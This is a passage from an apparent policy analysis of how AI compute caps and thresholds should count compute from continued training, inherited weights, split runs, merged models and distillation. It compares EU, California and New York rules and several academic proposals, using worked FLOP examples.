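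Given the advice about new compute, r is likely to be highest under a fast-growing cap, where continuation gains little anyway, and to fall under a flat one. If a developer puts every allowance into one model, the ratio of each year's new compute to everything inherited approaches g − 1. The new compute is always at least three times the inherited total with g = 4 and at least equal to it with g = 2, but falls towards half of it with g = 1.5. Under a flat cap, it is a quarter of the inherited total in the fifth year and a tenth in the eleventh. A flat cap still leaves the most room for accumulation, but the useful total probably levels off well before the FLOP count does.

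### More reinforcement learning on the same base

Developers can also keep a pretrained base model the same size and spend new compute on post-training, which used to take relatively little. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, and that it took about 14% in the largest case its authors knew of, excluding a small robotics model. It also cites estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would.

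Reinforcement learning for reasoning models made post-training a much larger part of development. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final training run than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Until about September 2024, most language models had used 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. With the new methods, tripling the small post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the large pretraining budget. Epoch AI roughly illustrates the change by suggesting that $2 million of post-training on top of $20 million of pretraining could match what had taken $2 million on top of $200 million.

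This makes an old base very valuable to a developer with a yearly allowance. Suppose the hypothetical developer uses 0.9×10^27 FLOP to pretrain a model in year 1 and 0.009×10^27 to post-train it. In year 2, it could triple the post-training compute with another 0.018×10^27, less than 1% of its new allowance, whereas tripling the pretraining compute would take another 1.8×10^27. Tripling the post-training compute four times would use 0.72×10^27 of the year 2 allowance, but a fifth tripling would take another 1.46×10^27 and exceed it. It is unknown whether every tripling would help as much as the first. Epoch AI expected the rapid growth in post-training to last little more than a year from September 2025, because once post-training makes up most of the total compute, tripling it requires nearly tripling the total.

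The model with the most accumulated compute isn't always the best base. Epoch AI thinks that post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken OpenAI too much time or too many experiments, partly because a larger model costs more to run on every practice task. Another reason, Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes, is that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* By the article's calculation, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the earlier trend, as much as the whole year 1 allowance in the example. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had learned to scale post-training on larger models.

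Outsiders know little about which released models share a base. Epoch AI's account doesn't identify the base of GPT-5, and the frequent updates that Erben and colleagues describe make such links harder to trace. DeepSeek, however, has said that it built R1 by adding reinforcement learning to the base of its earlier model V3. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Most of those are small adaptations by other people, but a frontier developer could keep building on its own base and release a series of stronger models over several years. Unless the law counts inherited compute, the pretraining compute would come out of only the first year's allowance.

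## Which earlier computation counts when training continues

A developer that keeps training the same model can put far more compute into it than one year's limit. Whether a law prevents this depends on how the regulator treats compute inherited from earlier training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.9×10^27 FLOP in year 1 (the inherited compute, h) and continues training it with 1.8×10^27 FLOP in year 2 (the new compute, u), when the ceiling for any single model is 2.0×10^27 FLOP. The regulator could count h and u in four ways.

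| Counting rule | Formula | Count (×10^27 FLOP) | Result in year 2 | Most new compute the developer could add (×10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compute only | u | 1.8 | Lawful | 2.0 |
| Full ancestry | u + h | 2.7 | Over the ceiling by 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Relative size: ancestry counts only if u is more than a third of h | u + h, or u alone | 2.7 | Over by 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Discount: half of the ancestry counts | u + 0.5h | 2.25 | Over by 0.25 | 1.55 |

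Only the new-compute rule allows the whole plan. It is also the easiest to apply, because the regulator needs no records from earlier years. But it limits only the compute added at each stage of training, so if the ceiling stayed at 2.0×10^27, the developer could add that much every year, and the model's total would reach 4.7×10^27 in year 3.

Under the full-ancestry rule, the regulator adds up the computation from every run in the model's direct line of descent. The hypothetical developer has 1.1×10^27 FLOP left under the cap at New Year. With a computer as fast as the one in the example run, the developer would use this up by the middle of June, with about 61% of the planned training done. If the cap rose to 4.0×10^27 FLOP in year 3, the developer could finish then.

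The relative-size rule gives the same count here because the new training is twice as large as the old. The rule changes the count only for lighter modifications, which may leave a model much as it was when the regulator first checked it. However, its sharp threshold makes the count jump from 0.30×10^27 FLOP if the developer adds 0.30×10^27 to 1.21×10^27 if it adds 0.31×10^27.

A worse problem is that the rule excludes earlier compute when it makes up most of the model. With a ceiling of 2.0×10^27 FLOP, a developer could add 0.6×10^27 to a model that already had 1.9×10^27 and reach 2.5×10^27 without a breach, because 0.6 is less than a third of 1.9. Another developer that added 1.8×10^27 to a model with 0.3×10^27 would breach the ceiling at only 2.1×10^27. The developer in the table could also reach the same 2.7×10^27 through four successive additions, each no more than a third of the total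 so far, without the regulator counting the old compute.

The discount rule counts roughly the share of old compute that is still useful. If the discount factor equalled that share, r, the ceiling would limit the model's total useful compute, which is arguably what a regulator cares about. The hypothetical continuation would be lawful only with a factor of 0.22 or less. The previous section's evidence on r includes an upper bound of 0.4, from progress in computer vision algorithms, and a value near 1, from small language models trained without a gap in which algorithms could improve. Nobody has measured r for frontier models, so a legislator would have to guess.

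The law would also have to state what the discount applies to in later years. Suppose the ceiling stays at 2.0×10^27, the factor is 0.5 and the developer always trains up to the limit. If the regulator halves last year's count of 2.0×10^27, the developer can add 1.0×10^27 every year, and the model's total compute grows without end. If the regulator halves all the compute the model has ever received, the total goes from 2.0 to 3.0 to 3.5×10^27 and approaches 4.0×10^27, the ceiling divided by the factor.

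### Why an allowance should leave ancestry out

Full ancestry suits a ceiling because comparing a model's computation with a ceiling doesn't use up any allowance. The regulator can compare the same 0.9×10^27 FLOP with the ceiling in year 1, again in year 2, and again for every other model that starts from the same checkpoint.

An allowance works by subtraction. The regulator deducted the 0.9×10^27 from the developer's account in year 1, when the chips did the work. If it deducted 2.7×10^27 in year 2, the developer would have paid for 3.6×10^27 FLOP over the two years but performed only 2.7×10^27. In general, if a developer trains a model in n stages of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, deducting the full ancestry each time charges it

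n × u₁ + (n − 1) × u₂ + … + uₙ.

Deducting a model's cumulative total from the annual allowance at every update would count the same computation repeatedly. If a developer pretrained a model with 0.9×10^27 FLOP in January and added 0.01×10^27 in each of the next eleven months, it would perform 1.01×10^27 FLOP in total, but the regulator would deduct about 11.5×10^27. A law with both an annual allowance and a ceiling on each model's total should therefore deduct only new computation from the allowance and test the cumulative total against the ceiling. In year 2 of the hypothetical case, the regulator would deduct 1.8×10^27 FLOP from the allowance and test 2.7×10^27 against the ceiling.

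Weights from outside the cap are harder to deal with. If a developer downloads a checkpoint from a company that the cap doesn't cover, the earlier training has never counted against anyone's allowance. Counting all of it against the developer's allowance would stop developers from using such models to get around the cap. It would also count 0.9×10^27 FLOP of someone else's training against a small firm that only wanted to fine-tune a free model. A reasonable middle course is to count the earlier training only if the developer paid for it or directed it.

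### What existing laws count

Under the EU guidelines, which earlier computation counts depends partly on who continues the training. The European Commission counts the original provider's later work as part of the same model's lifecycle, "rather than giving rise to new models". Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, takes this to mean that the original provider's later training never creates a new model. The hypothetical developer could triple its model's compute, and the Commission would still treat it as the same model.

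The general rule in Annex A.1 of the guidelines is to include in the total "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". When a provider builds on existing weights, for example by starting a new run from them, it must include the compute that trained those weights. The hypothetical model's cumulative compute is therefore 2.7×10^27 FLOP whether one treats it as a single model with a long lifecycle or as a new model that starts from an old one.

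The count generally includes the compute used to train the earlier models whose weights the new model inherits. Providers may leave out the compute used to train a model that contributed only through distillation, or to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. They may also leave out safety evaluations, which don't improve the model. For models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower total that includes only compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights.

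Recital 111 of the AI Act describes cumulative compute as covering activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", so a provider could claim that training after release doesn't count. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, since they tell providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's whole lifecycle. Drafters of a compute ceiling should settle this in the text, because a ceiling has to cover continued training after release.

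When another company modifies the model, a separate test determines who counts as the provider of the modified model and so has the legal duties. As a rule of thumb, the other company becomes the provider if its modification uses compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". The Commission expects a modification that large to change the model significantly and to create risks that the original provider couldn't have foreseen. It chose a ratio because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

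If another company modified the hypothetical year 1 model, it would become a provider if the modification used more than 0.3×10^27 FLOP. If the company didn't know the original compute and couldn't estimate it, the Commission would instead set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. That is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or ninety times lower. For a smaller model, the threshold would be a third of 10^23 FLOP.

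The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the one-third threshold is high enough for most developers to build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. Developers who exceed it mostly have to document only their own changes, but a company that modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily takes on the full systemic-risk duties. Few modifications currently reach the threshold, and the Commission may revise it as more compute goes into modifying models.

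Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ uses the one-third test to decide how much compute a model embodies. The test works tolerably well for dividing up paperwork, but a drafter who used it to count compute would be adopting the relative-size rule, with its jump at the threshold and its failure to account for large ancestor models.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law as enacted, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one with broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of uses. The compute counted includes the first training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" made to an earlier foundation model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* interprets this as cumulative compute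 from initial and all later training, so the hypothetical model would again count as 2.7×10^27.

The wording of SB 53 is less clear when two companies train the same model. The law places its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition. Suppose company A trains and publishes a model with 0.95×10^26 operations, and company B trains it for another 0.1×10^26. The resulting model, at 1.05×10^26 operations, seems to be a frontier model. But B has used only a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, and A's model never reached it, so perhaps neither company has any duties. One could also argue that B's computing power includes A's run, because the definition of a frontier model does. Under a ceiling, the simplest solution is to apply the limit to the model and forbid anyone from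 training it past that limit, regardless of who did the earlier work.

New York adopted the same definition by amending its law. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, along with any model that a developer had distilled from one of them. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

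The January 2026 bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier developer as SB 53 does and, apart from a cross-reference, uses the same sentence on which computation to include. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* interprets both states' thresholds as including later training on an earlier model. The amendment thus left New York counting only computation from a model's direct ancestry. Dropping the dollar test also spares developers from having to price computation they performed years earlier.

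A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, describes a fixed threshold instead. Fine-tuning a covered model (one large enough for the bill to apply) would have produced a new covered model only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations. That is 30% of the 10^26 operations at the bottom of the covered range, close to the EU's third, but only about 3% of the compute used for the hypothetical year 1 model. A fixed threshold can be applied without knowing how much compute the original model took, but it becomes easier to reach as models grow. The bill would have let a new state body set another figure from 2027.

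| Text | Compute that matters when training continues | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, Annex A.1 | The new training and the compute behind any inherited weights | Whether the model passes 10^25 FLOP and the law presumes high-impact capabilities |
| EU guidelines, one-third test | The modification, as a share of the original | Whether another company becomes the provider |
| SB 53 | The original run and later modifications | Whether the model passes 10^26 operations |
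| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The original run and later modifications | Whether the model passes 10^26 operations |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The fine-tuning alone, from 3×10^25 operations | Whether fine-tuning creates a new covered model |

The thresholds that classify a model by its total compute count all the compute used to train its ancestors, without a discount. This is weaker support for counting full ancestry under a ceiling than it seems. Once a model has passed 10^26 operations, counting more of its ancestry has no further effect on the developer. Under a ceiling, every inherited FLOP takes away one FLOP of future training, so a counting mistake harms the developer much more.

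By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

### Two proposals that go further back

Some writers would count more than the direct line of weights. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes counting computation back through every contributing model to the last significant human change. In the essay's appendixes, which detail the method, he calls the full set of computations a "compute causal graph" and requires a clear reason for treating any earlier computation as irrelevant.

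For a fine-tuned model, Aguirre's method adds together the compute used to train the base model, fine-tune it and prepare the fine-tuning data. This gives at least 2.7×10^27 FLOP for the hypothetical model. His illustrative limit for training is 10^27 FLOP, with a separate limit on how fast anyone may run a model. The year 1 model would be legal under the training limit, but the developer could add only 0.1×10^27 FLOP to it. An international agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved, or raise it if that seemed safe.

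The cut-off at human input may be hard to apply. The fine-tuning example makes it fairly clear that choosing new data for year 2 would not break the link to the year 1 weights. It is less clear whether the cut-off applies if people rewrite a tenth of a training set that another model produced.

Whether discarded attempts count also depends on human judgement. Suppose the developer made ten different continuations from the 0.9×10^27 checkpoint, each using 0.1×10^27 FLOP, and its engineers kept the best. Aguirre's method would count 1.0×10^27 FLOP for that model, though the developer used 1.9×10^27 in total. The method exempts trials that people discard by their own judgement, so if a program made the choice, all 1.9×10^27 would presumably count.

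A 2023 proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, would instead count all the computation in a run's causal history back to before September 2021. This includes base models, any models that generated training data, and the ancestors of those models. A developer could avoid this accounting by starting from random weights and using only data that it could prove existed before that date.

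A cutoff date is easier to check than a person's contribution, but it excludes more text each year. A developer that wanted the exemption in late 2026 could not use the previous five years of text. If it used text from the open web, that text would include the output of many chatbots, and a strict reading would add the training compute of each one. The Commission avoids this by excluding the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because providers may be unable to tell such data from the rest. Any count that a company must complete before it starts training seems to need such an exclusion.

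A regulator that traces computation back through several kinds of input can also count the same work twice. Suppose the year 1 model wrote some of the practice data for its own continuation. If the regulator added the parents' totals, it would count 0.9×10^27 twice, once for the inherited weights and once for the model that wrote the data. With 1.8×10^27 for the new run, the total would be 3.6×10^27. A law that counts causal history should state that each computation counts once, which brings the total to 2.7×10^27 plus the computation used to write the data.

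The 2023 proposal sets one limit above which inspectors must watch a run and a higher one above which the run is forbidden by default. Both would normally rise slightly every day, so a developer would gain almost nothing by waiting for the new year. If a ceiling rose evenly from 1.0 to 2.0×10^27 FLOP over a year, it would rise by about 2.7×10^24 FLOP a day, roughly 40% of what the example run's computer can perform in that time. With full ancestry, a model that had reached the ceiling could continue training at that reduced speed, so the ceiling would limit how quickly each line of models could accumulate computation.

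### Old models, open models and the cost of starting again

The main argument for counting all the earlier computation behind a model's starting weights is that a cap otherwise doesn't limit the total compute used to produce the model. Counting it mostly burdens developers who have a good reason to reuse old weights.

With full ancestry, continuing from an old checkpoint uses up part of the ceiling on compute that may have lost some of its value. At the limit, the continued model has a useful total of

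(L − h) + r × h,

where L is the ceiling, and this is less than L whenever r is below 1. If r is 0.4, the hypothetical developer's best lawful continuation is worth about 1.46×10^27 FLOP of fresh training, while a model trained from scratch could have the full 2.0×10^27. A developer that wants the strongest model, and has the allowance and the data for it, will start again. In doing so it spends an extra 0.9×10^27 FLOP in year 2. That would occupy all 190,000 H100s from the example run for about 137 days, and at 700 watts each the chips alone would use roughly 440 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

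The ceiling can also favour the stronger of two models. If r were 0.1, the barred model, trained with 2.7×10^27 FLOP, would be weaker than the lawful fresh one.

The effect of counting earlier computation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. A model trained right up to last year's limit takes up half of this year's if the ceiling doubles annually, and a quarter if it quadruples. The ceiling won't affect most people who adapt existing models, since a firm that fine-tunes the 0.9×10^27 model with another 0.01×10^27 reaches only 0.91×10^27. The penalty for continuing to train an old model is largest under a flat ceiling, where accumulation is also the greatest worry, so a regulator can't easily avoid the penalty without allowing accumulation.

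Under a flat ceiling, a model that had reached the limit could never be trained again, even to repair a security flaw or remove a dangerous behaviour. The regulator could approve particular repairs, or developers could leave room below the ceiling. Either would be safer than allowing a small tolerance over the model's lifetime, such as 1% of the ceiling. For a 2.0×10^27 FLOP ceiling, that tolerance would be 0.02×10^27 FLOP, which is enough to triple the post-training of the reasoning model in the earlier example. That would take 0.018×10^27 FLOP, and the developer might gain a great deal from it.

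A more practical difficulty is that the compute used in earlier training may be unknown. Under every rule except the new-compute rule, a regulator needs that figure, either to apply a discount or to judge whether the new training is large relative to the old. A developer usually has some records of its own older models, but someone who downloads an open-weight model may have only the weights and whatever the publisher chose to disclose.

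The number of parameters alone is a poor basis for estimating training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Chinchilla rule of 120N² gives 2.0×10^25 FLOP, about half of the 3.8×10^25 that follows from the model's actual training data. The estimate can be much further off for smaller models. The Commission's guidelines include a 600-million-parameter language model trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3×10^23 FLOP. The Chinchilla rule would give about 4×10^19, 3,000 times too low.

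The law would therefore need a default figure, and copying the one in the EU's one-third test would be a mistake. A low default makes the EU test stricter, because a modification only has to exceed a third of a smaller number. It would make an ancestry count more lenient. If the regulator assumed that the hypothetical year 1 model had taken 10^25 FLOP, the developer could add 1.99×10^27 in year 2, for a true total of 2.89×10^27.

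A better default would assume that an undocumented model used the full ceiling in force when it was released, unless someone proves a lower figure. For the hypothetical year 1 model, this would raise the count from 0.9×10^27 to 1.0×10^27, leaving only 0.1×10^27 less room for new training. For open models from before the cap, the regulator could publish one estimate for each widely used model, so that companies don't each produce their own. The regulator would sometimes be wrong, but everyone would know the figure before they started training, which is one of the things California's reviewers have to consider.

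Models trained before the cap also raise a question of fairness. Suppose one company already has a model trained with 2.5×10^27 operations when a ceiling of 2.0×10^27 takes effect. If the law counts only later training, that company can reach 4.5×10^27 in the first year, while a newcomer can reach only 2.0×10^27. Other companies would expect this and train as much as they could before the start date. If the law counts the earlier compute, the company can still use and sell its model but can't train it further until the ceiling rises above 2.5×10^27. This restriction hurts the company, but it removes the incentive to rush training before the cap takes effect.

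## Dividing one training effort into several runs

The start-date and completion-date rules work only if everyone agrees on what counts as one run. A developer can save a checkpoint and resume from it at any time, so it can declare the end of one run and the start of another whenever it likes. Suppose the developer in the example describes its six months of training as two runs of 0.6×10^27 FLOP, with the first ending and the second starting at New Year. The chips, data and weights are the same as before. Both rules now assign 0.6×10^27 FLOP to each year, as the accrual rule does, and the developer no longer exceeds its year 1 allowance.

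The developer doesn't have to cut the run at New Year. The table shows how much compute counts toward year 1 and year 2, in units of 10^27 FLOP.

| What the developer declares | Start-date rule | Completion-date rule | Accrual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1.2 and 0 (over the limit) | 0 and 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Two runs, cut on 1 December | 1.2 and 0 (over the limit) | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
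| Two runs, cut at New Year | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Two runs, cut on 1 March | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0 and 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.6 |

By choosing the date of the cut, the developer can assign between 0.6×10^27 and 1.2×10^27 to year 1 under the start-date rule, or between 0 and 0.6×10^27 under the completion-date rule. This developer does best under the start-date rule with a cut on 1 March, which uses all of the year 1 allowance before it expires. That leaves 1.8×10^27 for the rest of year 2, compared with 1.4×10^27 under accrual.

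Only accrual gives the same charges in every row. The other two rules need a linking rule that defines when the regulator treats separately declared runs as one. The linking rule must also cover the reverse case, because a developer may want to join unrelated runs. A developer with 1.0×10^27 FLOP of its year 1 allowance left on 31 December could declare two unrelated models as a single training programme, start the programme that evening and charge both models to year 1.

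Splitting a run over time does less to weaken a per-model ceiling. If the regulator counts inherited compute, the model's total at the end of the second half of the example run is 1.2×10^27 whether the developer declares one run or ten.

### Linking rules that already exist

The European Commission's concept of a model's lifecycle is a kind of linking rule, since it attaches all later development by the same provider to the original large pre-training run. It would join the two halves of the example run, but it would also join every update for years afterwards, which is too broad for a rule that decides which year's cap the compute counts against.

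Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a narrower rule for linking runs under American thresholds. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call disguised retraining, they propose that fine-tuning should count once it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the model, whether the developer does it at once or in instalments. The 15% is their rounded estimate of the smallest increase in compute that detectably improves a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.9×10^27 FLOP and then updates it every month with 0.03×10^27 FLOP. Each update uses about 3.3% of the original compute, but the fifth brings their combined total to 0.15×10^27 FLOP, or 16.7%, and the updates count from then on.

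Adding up the instalments matters because, if the regulator compared each update only with the latest version of the model, ten updates of 14% each would multiply the model's compute by 3.7 without any of them counting. But the 15% allowance would be too generous for a ceiling, since a model already at a limit of 2.0×10^27 FLOP could receive almost 0.3×10^27 FLOP more, thirty times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

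### Ten models combined into one

A developer can also divide the work by training several models at the same time and combining them afterwards. This makes no difference under an allowance, because the regulator adds up all the developer's runs, but it matters under a ceiling, which applies to each model separately.

Developers can combine models in several ways. An ensemble keeps the models separate and uses a program to send each question to the most suitable one or to choose the best of their answers. Merging averages the weights of models with the same design into one new model. Developers can also use existing models as the starting experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The Joint Research Centre's *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben and colleagues, has a separate counting rule for each method.

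- For an ensemble, they don't add the members' compute together, because combining the models changes no weights.
- For merged models, they count any shared base once and add the specialised training that each model received. If the developer averages several checkpoints from one run, only the new compute between checkpoints counts, which makes the total the same as for ordinary training.
- For what they call bootstrapped models, including a mixture of experts built from existing models, they count only the compute of the largest component.

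They test the last rule on ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, none of which exceeds the EU threshold alone. The table assumes that one developer trained all ten and shows how the count for the combined model depends on the method and on who is counting.

| How the developer combines the ten models | Erben and colleagues | European Commission (2025) | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 10^25, with no sum | Not mentioned | 10^26 |
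| Merging, with nothing in common | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Merging, with a shared base of 0.8×10^25 | 2.8×10^25 | 2.8×10^25 | 2.8×10^25 |
| Mixture of experts | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| The ten write private training text for an eleventh model, which itself takes 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25, plus the writing | 1.1×10^26, plus the writing |

(The figures leave out any training after the combination. The third row assumes that the Commission and Casper and colleagues would count a shared base only once, as seems natural.)

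The main argument for the largest-component rule is that a combined model mostly reuses abilities its parts already had. Erben and colleagues cite Khalifa and colleagues (2024) to support the claim that merging models doesn't increase capabilities in proportion to the compute. They also worry that counting all the compute would discourage useful techniques, since some companies routinely merge parallel branches of training. These are fair points for a threshold, because ten combined models of 10^25 FLOP each probably aren't as capable as one model of 10^26 FLOP.

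Erben and colleagues also warn that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Under a cap of 2.0×10^27 FLOP, a developer could build a mixture of experts from one model of 2.0×10^27 and nine of 1.9×10^27. The total would be 19.1×10^27, but the regulator would count only 2.0×10^27. Erben and colleagues see no evidence that anyone does this or that it would be an efficient use of compute, and they would reconsider the rule if such evidence appeared. A cap should instead start with a strict count, because a regulator can relax it after the evidence comes in but can't undo the training of a model that a lenient count allowed.

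The rules also treat very similar operations differently. Erben and colleagues count 10^26 FLOP when a developer averages ten unrelated models, but a tenth of that when it combines the same ten as a mixture of experts. They add the compute of separately trained text and image models that are fused into one multimodal model. A text model of 0.9×10^27 FLOP and an image model of 0.3×10^27 FLOP would therefore count as 1.2×10^27 if fused but 0.9×10^27 if combined as experts, and the boundary between the two methods isn't obvious.

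The Commission's rule avoids this problem because it treats combined weights like inherited ones and counts the compute used to train all of them. The total overstates the ability of some merged models, but a developer can't reduce it by combining the weights differently. This seems the better rule for a ceiling, with a clause saying that shared training counts only once.

Ensembles are harder to count. Casper and colleagues count everything upstream of an AI system, which they define as one or more models together with other software, so they would add together the compute of all ten members. A ceiling on each model would not combine them, and perhaps should not, because each member is already under the ceiling on its own. If compute were counted by system, a company that offered its customers a choice of ten lawful models through one automatic menu could break the law by adding the menu.

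Merging can also change which year the training compute counts toward. If a completion-date rule treated a merge as the end of every component's run, a developer could finish training ten models in November, merge them in January, and move all the compute to the new year. Averaging ten models of 2 trillion weights each takes only about 2×10^13 operations, which one H100 could do in a fraction of a second. The regulator should count each component's compute when its own training ends and treat the merge as a separate, tiny run.

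### A teacher and its student

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student can take much less compute to train than a similarly capable model trained without distillation. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60% less compute.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2 trillion active parameters, using 1.5×10^27 FLOP. The teacher generates 5 trillion tokens of text at about 4×10^12 FLOP per token, for a total of about 0.02×10^27 FLOP. The developer then uses 0.3×10^27 FLOP to train a student model, partly on this text.

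| Counting rule | Student's total (×10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues, if other models could reuse the teacher's text | 0.30 |
| Erben and colleagues, if the teacher instead scores 5 trillion tokens specifically for this student | 0.32 |
| European Commission, if the text is private | 0.32 |
| Casper and colleagues | 1.82 |

Erben and colleagues exclude reusable text because it doesn't itself update the student's weights, because auditors can't reliably find machine-written text in a dataset, and because a company that writes its own data shouldn't face a higher count than one that buys it. They also doubt that anyone could work out how much of a teacher's training compute ends up in a student's abilities. Their test is whether another model could use the output. In a training method for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, the prompts, answers and ratings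 don't count because they could train any model. The probabilities that the model's own earlier version assigns to each answer do count because they are useful only for that model. The difference hardly matters here, because the whole step took about 5×10^20 FLOP, compared with 4×10^25 for the original training.

The AI Act is harder to reconcile with this exclusion because Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The European Commission follows the recital for private data, and it will base its enforcement on its guidelines, according to the law firm Freshfields' commentary *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

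Casper and colleagues call distillation one of the most pertinent ways to obscure a model's total cost. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, although they say the developer produced V3 partly by distilling R1. The example shows how narrow a published figure can be, but it is a poor guide to adding up totals. R1 itself started from V3's base, so adding the two models' full totals would count that base twice.

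Pistillo and Villalobos propose two other solutions. A student could take on the duties of a regulated model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Alternatively, the threshold for students could be lowered by the same factor as distillation reduces compute, which they put at up to ten. The 60% saving in the comparison above is only a 2.5-fold reduction. With a ceiling of 2.0×10^27, a tenfold reduction would set the student's limit at 0.2×10^27 and make the hypothetical student illegal, while its much larger teacher remained legal.

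Unreleased teachers are less of a problem under a cap than under a threshold that takes effect when a company sells a model, because a cap applies to the training itself. Training the teacher has already used 1.5×10^27 FLOP of its developer's allowance, and no lawful teacher can exceed the ceiling. The remaining problem is a teacher outside the cap, such as a foreign company's model that answers questions for a fee. The student's developer benefits from that model's training, but the training doesn't count against anyone's allowance. Adding the teacher's training to the student's total would close this gap, but the seller may never disclose the figure, and a company that bought a few thousand answers shouldn't have to count all of it.

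### Seven principles, and work shared between companies

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting the cost and compute of AI development, but take no position on where a limit should be set.

| Principle | What it means for a divided effort |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends upstream of the final system | Includes teachers, discarded branches and every member of an ensemble |
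| Leave out open resources that already existed and were free | Could exempt a developer's own published checkpoint |
| Leave out work that only reduces risks to society | Matters only if a developer labels part of a run as safety work |
| Accept reasonable estimates | Helps when another company did part of the work |
| Require itemised reports that an auditor can check | Makes the developer describe each piece and its purpose |
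| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Provides a second check when the compute behind a purchased service is unknown |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Lets the regulator respond to new ways of combining models |

The first, second and fifth matter most when a training effort is divided into several runs. The fourth and sixth help mainly with purchased work, where the invoice lists the price but not the number of operations. A compute cap doesn't need a cost limit, though a regulator could still compare the cost with the number of operations.

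Casper and colleagues acknowledge that under the open-resource exemption, a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and leave its compute out of the next count. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released recently, for example within the six months before the new model's development began. Suppose the developer in the example publishes its weights at New Year, after using 0.6×10^27 FLOP. If it resumes training at once, the full 1.2×10^27 counts, but if it waits until August, only the second 0.6×10^27 does. Seven months is a long delay in this industry, but under a flat ceiling, a developer at the limit has no other way to continue training the model. A ceiling should therefore count a developer's own earlier work, however long ago it was published.

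An allowance alone can't handle work split between companies, because each company has its own account. If two subsidiaries of the same parent each trained half of the example run, a start-date rule would charge each with 0.6×10^27 in year 1, and both would be within their allowances of 1.0×10^27. Casper and colleagues define a developer in a way that can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. They add that this would stop partners with a formal agreement from passing open checkpoints to one another to stay below a threshold.

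Sister companies may not need an agreement to divide a training run, because their parent can direct them to do it. The definition should therefore include common ownership or control, and the whole group should share one compute allowance. California's SB 53 already combines affiliates' revenue when determining whether a developer is large, but it does not combine their compute.

For contractors, the simplest rule is to charge the compute to the company that orders the work and receives the weights. Charging the contractor too would count the same compute twice, and a cloud company that trained models for twenty clients would soon use up its allowance. The European Commission's one-third test for modified models is unsuitable for assigning compute, because two partners could divide a run into 0.9×10^27 and 0.29×10^27 FLOP. The second partner would have no provider's duties, since its share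 is less than a third of the first's.

If two independent developers with allowances of 1.0×10^27 each want to train one model together, the law could let them pool their allowances or treat them as one developer with a single allowance. Pooling keeps total training the same, so it is compatible with an allowance meant to limit that total. But it allows one model of 2.0×10^27, which neither company could have trained alone, so a government concerned about the strongest model would also need a ceiling on the compute used to train each model.

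### How other law decides that several acts are one

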